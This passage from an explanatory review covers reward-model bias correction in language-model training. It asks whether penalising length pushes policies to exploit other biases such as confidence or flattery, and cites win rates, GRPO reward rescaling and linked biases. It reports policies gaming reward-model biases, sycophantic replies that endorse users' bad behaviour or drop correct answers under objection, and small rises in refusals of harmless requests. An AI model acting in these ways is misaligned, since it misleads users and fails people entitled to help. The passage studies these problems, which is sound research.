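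Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) came closer to the recommended test in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A language model lists what makes an answer good, and the researchers use the list to build training pairs that differ in quality or only in irrelevant ways. Lamparth and colleagues report that policies trained with the corrected reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% without the correction, and gave answers about 4% shorter. In a separate best-of-*n* test, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The study used one 9-billion-parameter policy and did not measure confidence, but it suggests that correcting the reward model can clearly improve the win rate with only a small change in refusals.

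### Whether pressure always finds another outlet

The evidence does not support the claim that every correction moves the bias elsewhere. The classification includes a category for successful fixes, and the proof shows that bad outcomes can go unnoticed, but not how common they are. The only full demonstration in chat training used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and found a clear effect at one penalty strength. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reported the same kind of shift in image classifiers, where correcting one shortcut made the models depend more on another, but those models were not learning from a reward.

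In the three-feature example, deleting length from the reward does not affect confidence unless the two are correlated in the reference model's answers, so the "pressure" on length does not have to move to another feature. Deleting length does strengthen the push towards the other features if the algorithm rescales the reward, as GRPO does when it divides by the group's standard deviation. With three uncorrelated features that each have a standard deviation of 1, deleting one lowers the reward's standard deviation from √3 to √2, so the push towards each remaining feature grows by 22%. This applies to usefulness as well as confidence, so whether the policy improves depends on how much of the remaining reward measures something people want.

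Biases can also be linked, so fixing one may reduce another. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained to exploit only a reward model's bias toward length, or only its bias toward flattery, came to exploit the other as well. Lamparth and colleagues found the opposite link in 14,375 replies to people who had described their own bad behaviour. Replies that endorsed the behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so a length penalty might encourage flattery. In their training runs, however, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected.

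Developers can avoid part of the problem by changing what they reward, as OpenAI did with safe completions, instead of penalising a symptom. They would still have to test the trained policy, and the result can depend on which test they choose. If Lamparth and colleagues had measured quality only with multiple-choice questions, they would have recorded shorter answers with no loss of accuracy.
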